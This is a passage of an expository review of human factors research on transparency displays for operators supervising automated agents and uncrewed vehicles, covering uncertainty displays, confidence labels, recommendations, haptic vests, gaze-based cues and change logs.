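Uncertainty is the hardest part of the SAT model to display. The simplest method is to show a number, but people are poor at using probabilities, especially extreme ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rise from 0.95 to 0.99, which looks slight, but looks like a fivefold improvement when expressed as odds of 19 to 1 and 99 to 1. They recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers, and special training for operators who interpret forecasts.

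They reviewed several alternatives:

- Colour can grade each source the agent used. In a study by Rovira and colleagues, green marked a reliable source, yellow a partly reliable one and red a poor one. People who had this information lost less performance under heavy demand than people who did not.
- A wide margin around a vehicle's projected path can show that its route is uncertain.
- Fainter symbols can mark doubtful items. The later squad-member display used one solid red block and one faint block to mean that low resource use was certain and moderate use was possible.
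- A single icon can combine several measures of risk and trust. Chen and colleagues thought one such design packed in too many combinations to remember, some of them nearly identical.

A study of air traffic control by Bass and colleagues found that graphics showing the noise in the data helped people more than the automation's probability estimate did. Adding a projected path to those graphics did not significantly improve accuracy further.

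Chen and colleagues also advise that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. But the same research found that people become cautious when a choice is framed as a gain. Writing "80 percent chance of identifying the boat" instead of "20 percent chance of missing it" would therefore replace one bias with another. A display could give both figures, but operators would have more to read.

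Operators do not always welcome information about uncertainty. In the 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues, usability ratings appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that transparency as a whole helped performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty might harm usability and trust. But Mercado's participants found the display with uncertainty no less usable than the one with reasoning alone.

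The format varied along with the content in these studies, so it is difficult to say which mattered. The most promising format probably states both what the agent does not know and what it is assuming. For example, "The plan assumes that the camera can see through the fog" tells the operator what to check, whereas a faint icon shows only that something is in doubt.

### When there is no time to read

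A soldier under fire or a pilot with several tasks at once may have no time to read an agent's plan, reasoning and predictions. The experiments are only partly reassuring. Response times did not change with transparency in Mercado's study or the convoy study. In one of the two 2015 route-planning experiments, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more than basic information. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the advice to drop the reasoning when time is short, or whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency.

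A later Army study of pilots strengthened the objection. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested automation that estimates a pilot's workload and can take over one of several simultaneous tasks. They varied whether the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and whether the automation took over by itself or let the pilot choose. Each pilot worked under all four combinations.

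The transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002) and made pilots less efficient at managing multiple tasks. Pilots with the opaque display understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next (p = 0.005). Letting the pilot choose the handover had a larger effect on comprehension than the display did (p < 0.001) and led to more appropriate reliance on the automation. Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend the opaque display as the default, with additional information available on request or in suitable phases of flight.

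The pilots had a different job from Mercado's participants, which would explain why the two results look opposite. Mercado's participants had to judge a plan, and the agent's reasons were part of the evidence. The pilots had to keep several tasks going, so an explanation of why the automation had taken over a task was one more thing to read. A pilot who chooses to hand over a task has to think about its current state first, which may be why voluntary handovers preserved comprehension so well. The study used a laboratory simulation with 24 people, so the recommendation to hide information by default needs testing in more realistic flying before anyone applies it widely. The finding on voluntary handovers seems safer to act on because it agrees with the older work on passive monitoring.

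Another answer to the objection is to have operators do some of the reading when they are not busy, because much of what they need to know about a planning agent stays the same from one mission to the next. In the harbour example, a briefing could explain that the software ranks vehicles mainly by speed and does not receive the weather messages. The operator would then know to check the fog without an on-screen prompt, and the screen could be kept for information specific to the current mission.

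IMPACT already used a system of this kind, called Playbook, which was developed by Miller and colleagues and holds templates for common manoeuvres. An operator can call up a "play" with a few spoken words and then modify it. This works only because the operator and the software already share a definition of the play, as members of a sports team do. After the mission, the operator could go through the log and compare each recommendation with what happened. This is explanation in Endsley's sense, and it could reveal a pattern that no single decision would show, such as repeatedly sending the drone into fog.

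Preparation cannot cover facts that emerge during the mission, a software update can make what the operator learned wrong, and people have to remember the briefing when they need it. The Army experiments varied what was on the screen during the task, so they do not show how much of the live display a good briefing could replace. The squad-member study is a reason for some caution, because its students spent about 45 minutes learning to use the display, and nobody in the group shown forecasts named them as useful.

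## Which parts of a transparent display help, and for whom

The Army experiments usually changed several things at once. A fuller display gave more facts in a new format, usually next to a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which part helped. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since added and removed each part separately, using much the same task each time.

### Choosing between two vehicles

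The task resembles Mercado's. A participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. Each vehicle has three figures: how long it will take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it will burn. Lower is better for all three. A table gives each figure a weight for that mission, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent. Symbols on the map mark rain, traffic and other conditions and show how much each one changes a figure, but a condition matters only if it is on a vehicle's route. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant chooses Plan A or Plan B.

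Suppose arrival time has a weight of 80 percent. The aerial vehicle needs 10 minutes and the ground vehicle 13, but rain adds 5 minutes to the aerial route, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the aerial vehicle. With low transparency, the participant sees a table whose largest row is arrival time, which shows only that the Recommender used the weights. To catch the mistake, the participant has to redo the calculation from the map.

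With high transparency, the screen also shows a bar for each vehicle's arrival time, with a symbol above it for every condition the Recommender took into account. The aerial vehicle's bar shows 10 minutes and has no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares the bar with the map can find the mistake quickly. But the clue is a missing symbol, and the graph looks as tidy as it would if the Recommender were right.

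*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gave this task to 131 undergraduates. Each did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, and had up to 25 seconds per decision. The Recommender was right in 75 percent of missions. Some of its correct recommendations contained harmless errors, so participants who rejected every plan with a mistake in its graph would have rejected some correct ones.

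For 67 of the participants, the screen also showed whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained beforehand that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent. The other 64 participants saw no labels.

The table gives effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a change in the display accounts for, setting aside the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The last column covers only the participants who saw the labels.

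| Measure | High compared with low transparency | "Highly" compared with "somewhat" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | more often (0.34) | more often (0.23) |
| Rejecting wrong advice | no significant difference | less often (0.23) |
| Telling correct from wrong advice | better (0.16) | no significant difference |
| Tendency to agree | stronger (0.18) | stronger (0.47) |
| Time for correct decisions | shorter (0.09) | shorter (0.48) |
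| Workload | lower (0.07) | lower (0.28) |
| Trust | higher (0.05) | measured only after each block |
| Usability | higher (0.05) | measured only after each block |

High transparency made people faster and much more likely to accept good advice, but they caught no more of the Recommender's mistakes. This is easy to miss, because the standard measure of telling correct from wrong advice improved. That measure, d′, and the measure of the tendency to agree, c, come from signal detection theory:

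d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A negative c means the person tends to agree with the advice.

Suppose someone accepts 80 percent of the Recommender's correct advice and 40 percent of its wrong advice. Then d′ is 1.09, c is −0.29, and the person makes the right choice in 75 percent of missions, the same score as always agreeing with this Recommender. If a better display raises acceptance of correct advice to 88 percent and leaves acceptance of wrong advice at 40 percent, d′ rises to 1.43, c falls to −0.46, and the person makes the right choice in 81 percent of missions. The display improves the person's choices overall but does not help them reject wrong advice.

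Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of the group's earlier experiments that showed the same pattern, one that gave participants a second task and one that put them under time pressure. In both, transparency improved the use of advice mainly because participants accepted good advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree. The results were worse in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, in which people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became less able to tell it from correct advice.

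This weakens the most encouraging Army result, in which Mercado's participants rejected far more bad plans when the display was fuller. The results may differ because the systems made different kinds of mistake. Mercado's agent reasoned properly but lacked facts that participants had in their messages, so they could spot the gap just by reading its reasoning. The Recommender miscalculated, and people had to check its arithmetic to find the error. No study has put both kinds of mistake into one task, so this is only a likely explanation.

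People seem to check automated advice more when they expect mistakes. Participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. High transparency helped them reject wrong recommendations when they expected poor advice, but not when they expected good advice. Transparency may therefore do little to help remote supervisors catch errors, because companies generally give them automation that is right nearly all the time.

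### Why the confidence labels did not help

Participants who saw the confidence labels did no better on any measure than those who did not, although the last column of the table shows that they used the labels. When the Recommender was only "somewhat" confident, they caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A confidence label can improve a decision by changing which plan is the better choice. The label could not do that here, because advice given with "somewhat" confidence was still right 60 percent of the time, so anyone unable to check it should have accepted it anyway. A label could also help by prompting people to check advice more carefully when they need to. Participants took longer on missions with "somewhat" confident advice, but they were not significantly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice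 (p = 0.29), even when the bars were there to check.

McGuirl and Sarter reported a better result in 2006. Pilots who saw how confident a decision aid was about icing on their aircraft were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But when the aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25 percent of the time, so rejecting all such advice would usually have been correct, and some pilots said they had done that. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the two studies therefore put participants in quite different positions.

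Confidence labels may also be more useful to people who have another task and less time to check. Some experiments with graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", found a benefit under those conditions. This would be worth testing with the vehicles, since most remote operators have more than one task.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg also found no benefit from confidence estimates, this time in a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. However, people followed the aid more and performed better if they had read before the task which features of the situation it used. This is some support for briefing operators in advance, which the Army experiments did not test, although following the aid more helps only while its advice is mostly good.

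The failure of confidence labels is compatible with Mercado's finding that showing uncertainty helped. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about conditions, such as fog, from confidence in the final answer. An operator can't tell from a label such as "somewhat confident" what to check.

Confidence labels also depend on how well the software estimates its own accuracy. In the experiment they were accurate because the researchers had matched them to how often the advice was right. The planning software in the harbour example would have reported high confidence in sending the drone, since it never received the message about fog. Tatasciore and colleagues warn about this case, in which the automation has missed some information or has no access to it, and people relax because the reported confidence is high.

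### Information without a recommendation

In all these experiments, the extra information came with advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, asked whether people would do better with the information alone. They reasoned that people who must decide for themselves have more reason to study the screen, while people given a recommendation may be tempted to stop early.

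The 142 students in the experiment each used one of three displays. A group of 46 had only the map and the weights. A group of 48 also had bars showing each vehicle's calculated figures, and another 48 could see how the system had calculated them, including which conditions it had counted. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, with up to a minute for each. The figures and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. After choosing a vehicle, students who had the bars also had to judge whether the figures were accurate.

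As the researchers expected, students judged the accuracy of the figures better when they had no recommendation. But the extra information significantly improved their choice of vehicles only when it came with a recommendation. Recommendations by themselves made choices faster and more accurate. More information made decisions faster, made the work feel easier, and raised ratings of trust and usability.

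This is probably partly because the bars leave the hardest step to the student. They show which vehicle is faster, which is harder to discover and which uses less fuel, but the student still has to weigh these three factors against one another. If a bar is wrong, the student first has to notice the error and work out the correct figure. A recommendation already takes all three factors into account, so the student only has to check the bars for a reason to reject it. Students without the bars also had all the facts they needed on the map and a minute to do the calculation, so the bars would have saved them effort without adding information.

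In the experiment, students given a recommendation sent the right vehicle more often but were worse at judging whether the system's figures were accurate, which is part of what Endsley calls agent SA. A researcher who recorded only one of these results would keep or remove the recommendation depending on which one it was. The choice between arrows and shading in search and rescue raised the same problem, but there was less evidence for it.

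How much the lost awareness matters depends on what the operator has to do when the software fails. The recommendation is worth having if the worst outcome is a somewhat slower vehicle, but if the operator may have to take over planning for an hour, it matters that they have noticed which figures the system tends to get wrong. The experiment did not include such a takeover. It also tested only a narrow part of situation awareness, because participants judged only whether the figures were accurate, and did so after making their choice. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure awareness in the confidence experiment.

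### Telling people to be careful

Another remedy for trusting advice too much or too little is to alert people when they do it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the same university, tested this in the vehicle task. Some participants received a message to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate, while others received no such feedback. All participants worked with both low and high transparency.

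The feedback did not help people use advice more accurately or increase the benefit of transparency. High transparency again improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. The message had much the same weakness as the "somewhat confident" label. It told people to take care but did not point to the missing rain symbol, so anyone who did not know how to find the mistake would only have looked at the screen for longer.

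### People who gain nothing from the display

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment on letting people choose how much information they see. It was planned around an average gain of 0.43 standard deviations in how accurately people use advice, based on the same research group's earlier comparisons of high with low transparency. This small to medium effect could mean that everyone gains a little, or that some people gain a lot and others nothing.

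Whether transparency helps seems to depend on the operator's attention control, broadly the ability to keep one's mind on what the task requires. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave participants advice with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency made people with higher attention control more accurate but did not benefit those with lower attention control.

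A fuller display therefore helps least the people who find it hardest to manage the information. The researchers suggest that this may matter for how employers select and train operators, and for how designers lay out the screen. Selection is the quickest of the three remedies, but I would be cautious about it.

The participants already differed in attention control, so the gap might partly reflect a related trait, such as motivation or general ability. Attention also varies within one person. If fatigue has an effect similar to that of low attention control, an operator who benefits from the bars when rested may get no benefit from them when tired, though the study did not test this.

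The Western Australia studies have the usual limits of laboratory work. The experiments on confidence labels and on recommendations tested students with an average age of about 20. Tatasciore and colleagues also acknowledge that their task lacks the complexity and competing demands of real vehicle management.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole nuclear power plant.

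The first two experiments dealt with automation in individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protections, automatic programs, and interlocks, which block an action when conditions are unsafe. These devices act constantly and often out of sight. When an interlock stops a pump, for example, the operator's screen may show only that the pump has stopped. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component concerned and added screens for following controllers and programs in detail. Operators also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation had done.

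In the third experiment, software carried out the operating procedures during a cold start-up of the plant. The crew monitored the software and stepped in when it was interrupted. Separate displays showed which part of a sequence was running, any alerts, the actions still to come and the actions the software had already taken. Without those displays, operators had to infer the software's progress from the state of the plant.

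Operators with component-level displays responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex, according to the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). Their ratings of their own awareness did not change in the first experiment, where spoken messages left out the reason for a failure, but rose in the second, where the messages gave the reason as well as naming the failed equipment. These were SART ratings, so they are better evidence of confidence than of awareness, but they fit the idea that operators need to know why a failure happened.

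The displays for the procedure software brought no such gains. Crews achieved no more of their goals, reported the same workload and scored no better on a measure of how well they followed the process. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. The displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant and toward the software running it.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the harm done by hidden automation in individual components, but that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to software agents. Their reason, as Tatasciore and colleagues relay it, is that a display for one component barely changes the job, whereas adding transparency to a whole system of work can change the operators' roles, the division of tasks and the teamwork, which can have unplanned effects.

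The placement of information could explain some of the difference between the third experiment and the earlier ones. The third experiment changed the kind of automation, but it also moved the information onto separate screens, whereas much of the information in the earlier experiments sat beside the component it described. An experiment that put the software's current step next to the valve it was opening would help separate the effect of placement from that of the kind of automation.

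Hidden automation can do harm. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. The aircraft's developers had deliberately designed an automatic flight-control function to work without the pilots noticing it. Confusingly, engineers in some fields also call hiding automation "transparency", because users see through the automation as if it were not there. Skraaning and colleagues prefer the term "apparency" for making automation visible.

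### Why the reviews disagree

In 2017, Bhaskara reviewed five experiments and concluded that some transparency seemed to improve performance but that too much could reduce it. In 2020, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft also reviewed five experiments and likewise found that more transparency did not consistently bring better results.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is more favourable. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Nine measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. Only two of the 17 found an increase in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider transparency promising when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work, and less clearly so when they only monitor it. Twelve of the experiments used people who were not experts in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to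 176 people.

These reviews report the direction of each study's result but do not calculate an average effect. Meta-analyses do, and two from 2023 seem to conflict. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also increased situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Wickens co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the paper summarising it, so the summary is not an independent endorsement.

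Rajabiyazdi (2023) is much more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, which draws on her doctoral work. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and pooled ten. She concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten do not show that transparency improves task performance on average. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model, and showing them the model's reasoning had no demonstrable benefit.

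The choice of studies explains some of the disagreement. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent's team included 81 studies. Their definition of transparency included raw data, the automation's confidence in its own judgement, and instructions about how an aid works. Each of Rajabiyazdi's ten comparisons tested a display with and without one type of information. This isolates the effect of that information more clearly, but it excludes displays that add several types together, as Mercado's fullest one did. It also leaves few studies, and eight of the ten comparisons required intermediate skill, so they offer almost no evidence about novices or experts.

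Designing displays from the same model does not make experiments comparable. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers who followed the Army's SAT model had put different content at the same level of the model, sometimes within a single interface. They thought it was too early to call the model validated. The average result for "transparency" across such studies may not describe any particular display.

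The choice of outcome also matters, because accuracy can rise simply when people agree with an aid more often. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time and people agree with it at random in 80 percent of cases, they will be right 74 percent of the time. If a new display raises random agreement to 95 percent, they will be right 86 percent of the time without understanding anything better. Greater dependence could therefore explain some of the accuracy gain Sargent found. Her team also examined how people responded when the automation failed, which is where extra dependence would do harm, so dependence cannot be assumed to explain the whole effect. But an accuracy score that combines accepted good advice with rejected bad advice would hide what happened in Western Australia.

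The studies also differ in their tasks. Someone choosing between two proposals can use the agent's reasons immediately, while a nuclear plant crew watching a start-up may have nothing to decide for long stretches. Transparency should therefore show a larger benefit when most of the pooled studies involve choosing between proposals than when more of them involve monitoring.

Finally, "cannot conclude that it helps" is a weaker claim than "it does not help". In an invented example, ten studies with samples of ordinary size show an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, with true effects that vary between systems by about 0.5. The plausible range for the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero. With 81 such studies, the range would narrow to between 0.16 and 0.44, and the benefit would be clear. Two sound analyses can therefore reach different conclusions even if the underlying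 average is the same.

Even a reliable average would not tell a designer what would happen if a new system were made transparent, which is the question Rajabiyazdi asks. Answering it requires a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in one further system is likely to fall. Even with 81 studies, the range in the invented example runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, so the display could do real harm in some systems. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed study quality or publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, or pooled the 12 experiments that measured situation awareness.

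## Vibration, eye tracking and change alerts for operators who monitor vehicles

A transparent display helps only an operator who is looking at it. Someone who watches several vehicles must first notice that one needs attention. That need may arise only once in a long shift, after the operator's vigilance has faded. Designers have tried to direct operators' attention with vibrating vests, cues that depend on where the operator is looking, and lists of what has changed.

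### The cost of a second agent

In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a person monitors two agents at once. One type of agent recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task, and the 12 undergraduates had to check its recommendations against late information. The other type kept a ship on a planned track, and the students had to decide from four readings whether to leave the system alone, watch it more closely or take over. The total number of tasks was the same whether they monitored one agent at a time or two together.

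Monitoring two agents at once raised average workload from 39.8 to 48.3 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and lowered self-rated SA from 25.0 to 16.6 (p = 0.001). Participants also reported more trouble keeping track of what the agents were doing. Self-rated SA was lower with two agents of different types (15.1) than with two of the same type (18.2), possibly because each type requires its own mental model. This difference is less certain, because agent type had no significant effect on SA in a second experiment with 22 students (p = 0.180).

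The drop in SA partly repeats the workload result because the researchers used SART, which can give a lower score when a task is harder, even if the person knows just as much. They measured accuracy only in the second experiment, which varied how much of the agents' reasoning participants saw. Showing the reasoning raised accuracy from about 75 to 82 percent and reduced workload. This suggests that a better display can offset some of the difficulty of monitoring several agents, but a comparison of one agent with two is weak evidence about an operator who has ten.

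### Feeling where a hazard is

An operator watching several camera feeds has little visual attention to spare, so some designers use haptic displays, which communicate through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone using three large screens, the vest, or both.

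Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful driving or flying. A sound then signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged on the participant's vehicle at 15 metres a second. They could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle, or 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants took as long as they wanted, then pressed a key and reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order.

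The screens showed four camera views and were off when participants used the vest alone. The vest vibrated for one second on the back to show the direction of each approaching vehicle. For the drone, an extra vibration on the upper chest meant the other aircraft was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. The researchers used single points because sweeping vibrations had confused people in pilot tests with several hazards.

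The table gives the average ratings after each trial, including the three parts of the SART score.

| Vehicle and display | SA score | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, screens | 21.3 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Ground, vest | 23.7 | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Ground, both | 25.5 | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens | 16.0 | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
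| Drone, vest | 21.5 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

Participants rated their SA higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone (p = 0.007), and higher with both than with the screens alone (p = 0.004). Using both did not significantly improve SA over the vest alone, but it did raise ratings of understanding (p = 0.039). Workload did not differ significantly between displays. The drone was harder to monitor than the ground vehicle, with lower SA (p = 0.017) and higher workload (p < 0.001).

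Wang and colleagues suggest that a few vibrations worked better than three large screens because people had more attention to spare without the screens. They draw on a theory by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, in which tasks interfere less with each other when they use different senses. A simpler explanation is that participants wearing the vest didn't have to search for the hazards. The software already had each hazard's position and turned it into a vibration, while people using the screens had to find the hazards in four video feeds. An arrow on the screen for each hazard might have worked just as well. The experiment therefore compares processed information with raw video as much as it compares touch with sight.

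The cameras may also have put the screens at a disadvantage. For the drone, views from above and below replaced the views to the front left and front right. If these cameras had the same 120-degree field of view as those on the ground vehicle, none would have shown an aircraft approaching at the drone's height from directly left or right.

The vest's advantage in SART score seems to have come more from making the situation easier to follow than from improving how well people felt they understood it. For the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens. Lower demand accounted for 3.3 of those points and better understanding for 2.0. The difference in understanding between the vest and the screens was not significant for the two vehicles together (p = 0.092).

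Wang and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that vibration alone is sufficient for hazard awareness. They do not report how accurately participants located the hazards, so someone who confidently misread the vest could still have scored well. Every trial also contained a hazard, announced by a sound after about ten seconds. The experiment therefore tested how people locate a hazard they are expecting, and is weak evidence of whether they would notice a rare one. A vibration also gives only a direction, so an operator deciding whether to stop a vehicle still needs to see the picture to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

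Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch cues to a visual display improved performance, most of all under high workload. However, *Eyes on the Mission* cites studies in which people misjudged where a vibration was or what it meant.

### Cues for what the operator has not looked at

A vibration interrupts every operator, including one who has already seen the hazard. *Eyes on the Mission* used a drone simulation to test cues that appear only when the operator seems to have missed something. Twenty-five participants, mostly students in military training, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy. Three simulated operators flew drones to search for missile threats, and the participant could hold the convoy, reroute it or reassign the drones. An eye tracker recorded where the participant looked on the main map display.

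The software links each important event to an area of the display. When the enemy shoots down a drone, for example, the software checks whether the participant looks at the relevant area within three seconds. A message about the loss appears below the map only if the participant does not. In the same way, a communication status label turns red when a link fails, and a red box flashes around a target on the timeline when an air strike is late.

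Each participant did one run with the cues and one without. The score was out of 100, with 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for the time taken and 15 for reporting late strikes. Scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only among participants who had done the run without cues first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both runs (p = 0.770).

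The researchers suggest that practice added to the benefit of the cues for people who had them second. Practice could also explain the other group's result, by making up for the loss of the cues in the second run. If cues and practice helped about equally, the cues did help, but they account for only about half of the first group's improvement. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task.

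The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. The median for complex decisions was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, and for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with them and 4 without. Participants spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar with the cues, a median of 13 seconds instead of 19 (p = 0.046). The paper's highlights present this as more efficient looking, but its discussion gives a more likely explanation, which is that people have more reason to check a convoy that is losing health.

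In interviews, participants who remembered the cues found them useful. One said that after a message about a lost drone, they would check whether it had been covering a critical area and, if so, plan when to send another. But 88 percent of participants reported not noticing the cues. The researchers suggest that the cues may have worked without conscious attention. Participants may also have read the messages without realizing they were anything special. Since the study did not measure SA, it cannot show whether the cues improved people's understanding or just prompted them to act.

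The three-second rule also depends on people noticing what they look at. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) distinguishes changes people never look at from changes they look at but miss because other tasks take up their attention. The eye tracker can detect only the first kind of failure.

The cues appeared on only one of several displays, so a participant facing another display could miss them. The researchers have therefore begun testing sounds. They also discarded two participants' runs with the cues because they could not calibrate the eye tracker properly.

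### What draws people's attention

The three-second rule is the same for everyone, but people may differ in what they overlook. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) describe a tool that builds an "attention profile" of a robot operator, the recurring patterns in when and why that person looks from one view to another. Twelve novices watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots working indoors, with three camera views of each. The tool then replayed some of their gaze shifts so they could explain them. A language model grouped the explanations into patterns for them to confirm or correct.

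Participants looked across to the other robot more often than expected by chance when it was handling objects, and less often when it was driving or idle. They agreed only modestly about which actions drew their attention (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agreement was higher, at 0.54 to 0.70, among people who had watched the same kind of scene.

People's lack of attention to idle robots could be a problem in remote supervision, because a stopped robot may be stuck. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover an object. An alert for a robot that stops unexpectedly may therefore be more useful than one for a robot using its gripper, which people tend to watch anyway.

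The profiles are at an early stage. Participants had to talk aloud as they watched, which may have changed where they looked, and some were unsure whether they were remembering their reasons or inventing them afterwards. Zhou and colleagues did not measure SA or test a display based on a profile. They also warn that employers could use the data for surveillance.

### Catching up after an interruption

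*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of what operators can miss while they are away. A threat has appeared on a drone's route, and the operator can send the drone around it to the north or south. North is better because the threat moved south while the operator was away, but the current map does not show that movement.

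People are poor at detecting such changes and overestimate how well they will do. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, report that participants with tools comparable to those in US Navy ships' combat centres correctly identified only 34 percent of critical aircraft changes. Their confidence ratings fell by 26 percent after they tried the task.

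Smallman developed CHEX (Change History EXplicit), which detects significant changes and lists them in a table. Each row gives the time, the aircraft and what changed, and selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared CHEX with an ordinary map, two kinds of replay, and red markers on aircraft that had changed. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft and reported changes such as a sudden descent. Five times in each 15-minute run, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

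The table compares three of the displays. The response times leave out the interruptions themselves.

| Display | Changes reported | Response time while watching | Response time after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Replay made people slower because they spent time watching it and still had to spot the changes themselves. They still used it more than 30 times per run on average. The red markers helped people notice that an aircraft had changed but didn't help them work out what it had done. People often guessed, and they made more errors with the markers than with any other display.

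Scott and colleagues tried to improve replay by adding a timeline with a bookmark for each event. Nine students supervised four simulated drones and left six times for a two-minute task in another room. Those with the timeline detected 90 percent of the events that happened while they were away, and those without it detected 75 percent. Recovery time did not differ significantly (p = 0.632). Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant, but the p-value of 0.102 is above even their lenient threshold of 0.1.

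The experiment divided nine people among three displays, so it is more useful for design ideas than as a test. Several participants found the timeline cluttered. They used the bookmarks for threats and targets to make decisions, but looked at the bookmarks for the drones' status only when they had to list what had happened. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the operator's goals.

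The results for CHEX are much stronger, but the task suited it unusually well, because participants only had to report changes and the table listed every change for them. *Supporting dynamic change detection* gave CHEX a harder test, in which 51 students defended a ship in a simulated air battle. They had to judge how dangerous each aircraft was, schedule missiles, and notice when a harmless aircraft became a threat. The students with CHEX were worse at detecting these changes than those without it, and reported higher workload. CHEX helped only in a second experiment, where detecting changes was again the only task.

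The table probably did harm because it was one more thing to watch. Most remote operators also have several tasks, so a change log that is always on screen could make their monitoring worse. It may be more useful just after an interruption, if the operator has a moment to read it before taking over.

### False alarms and missed events

In these simulations, the software had exact information about which events had happened. A real detector relies on imperfect sensors, and if hazards are rare, even a good detector will give mostly false alarms. For example, a hazard might occur in one minute out of every 1,000, and the detector might catch 99 percent of hazards and give a false alarm in 1 percent of the other minutes. The operator would then get about ten false alerts for every real one, and after a few shifts would have good reason to respond slowly.

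Engineers could make the detector less sensitive. If this cut false alarms to one in 1,000 minutes but made the detector miss one hazard in five, about 44 percent of alerts would be real.

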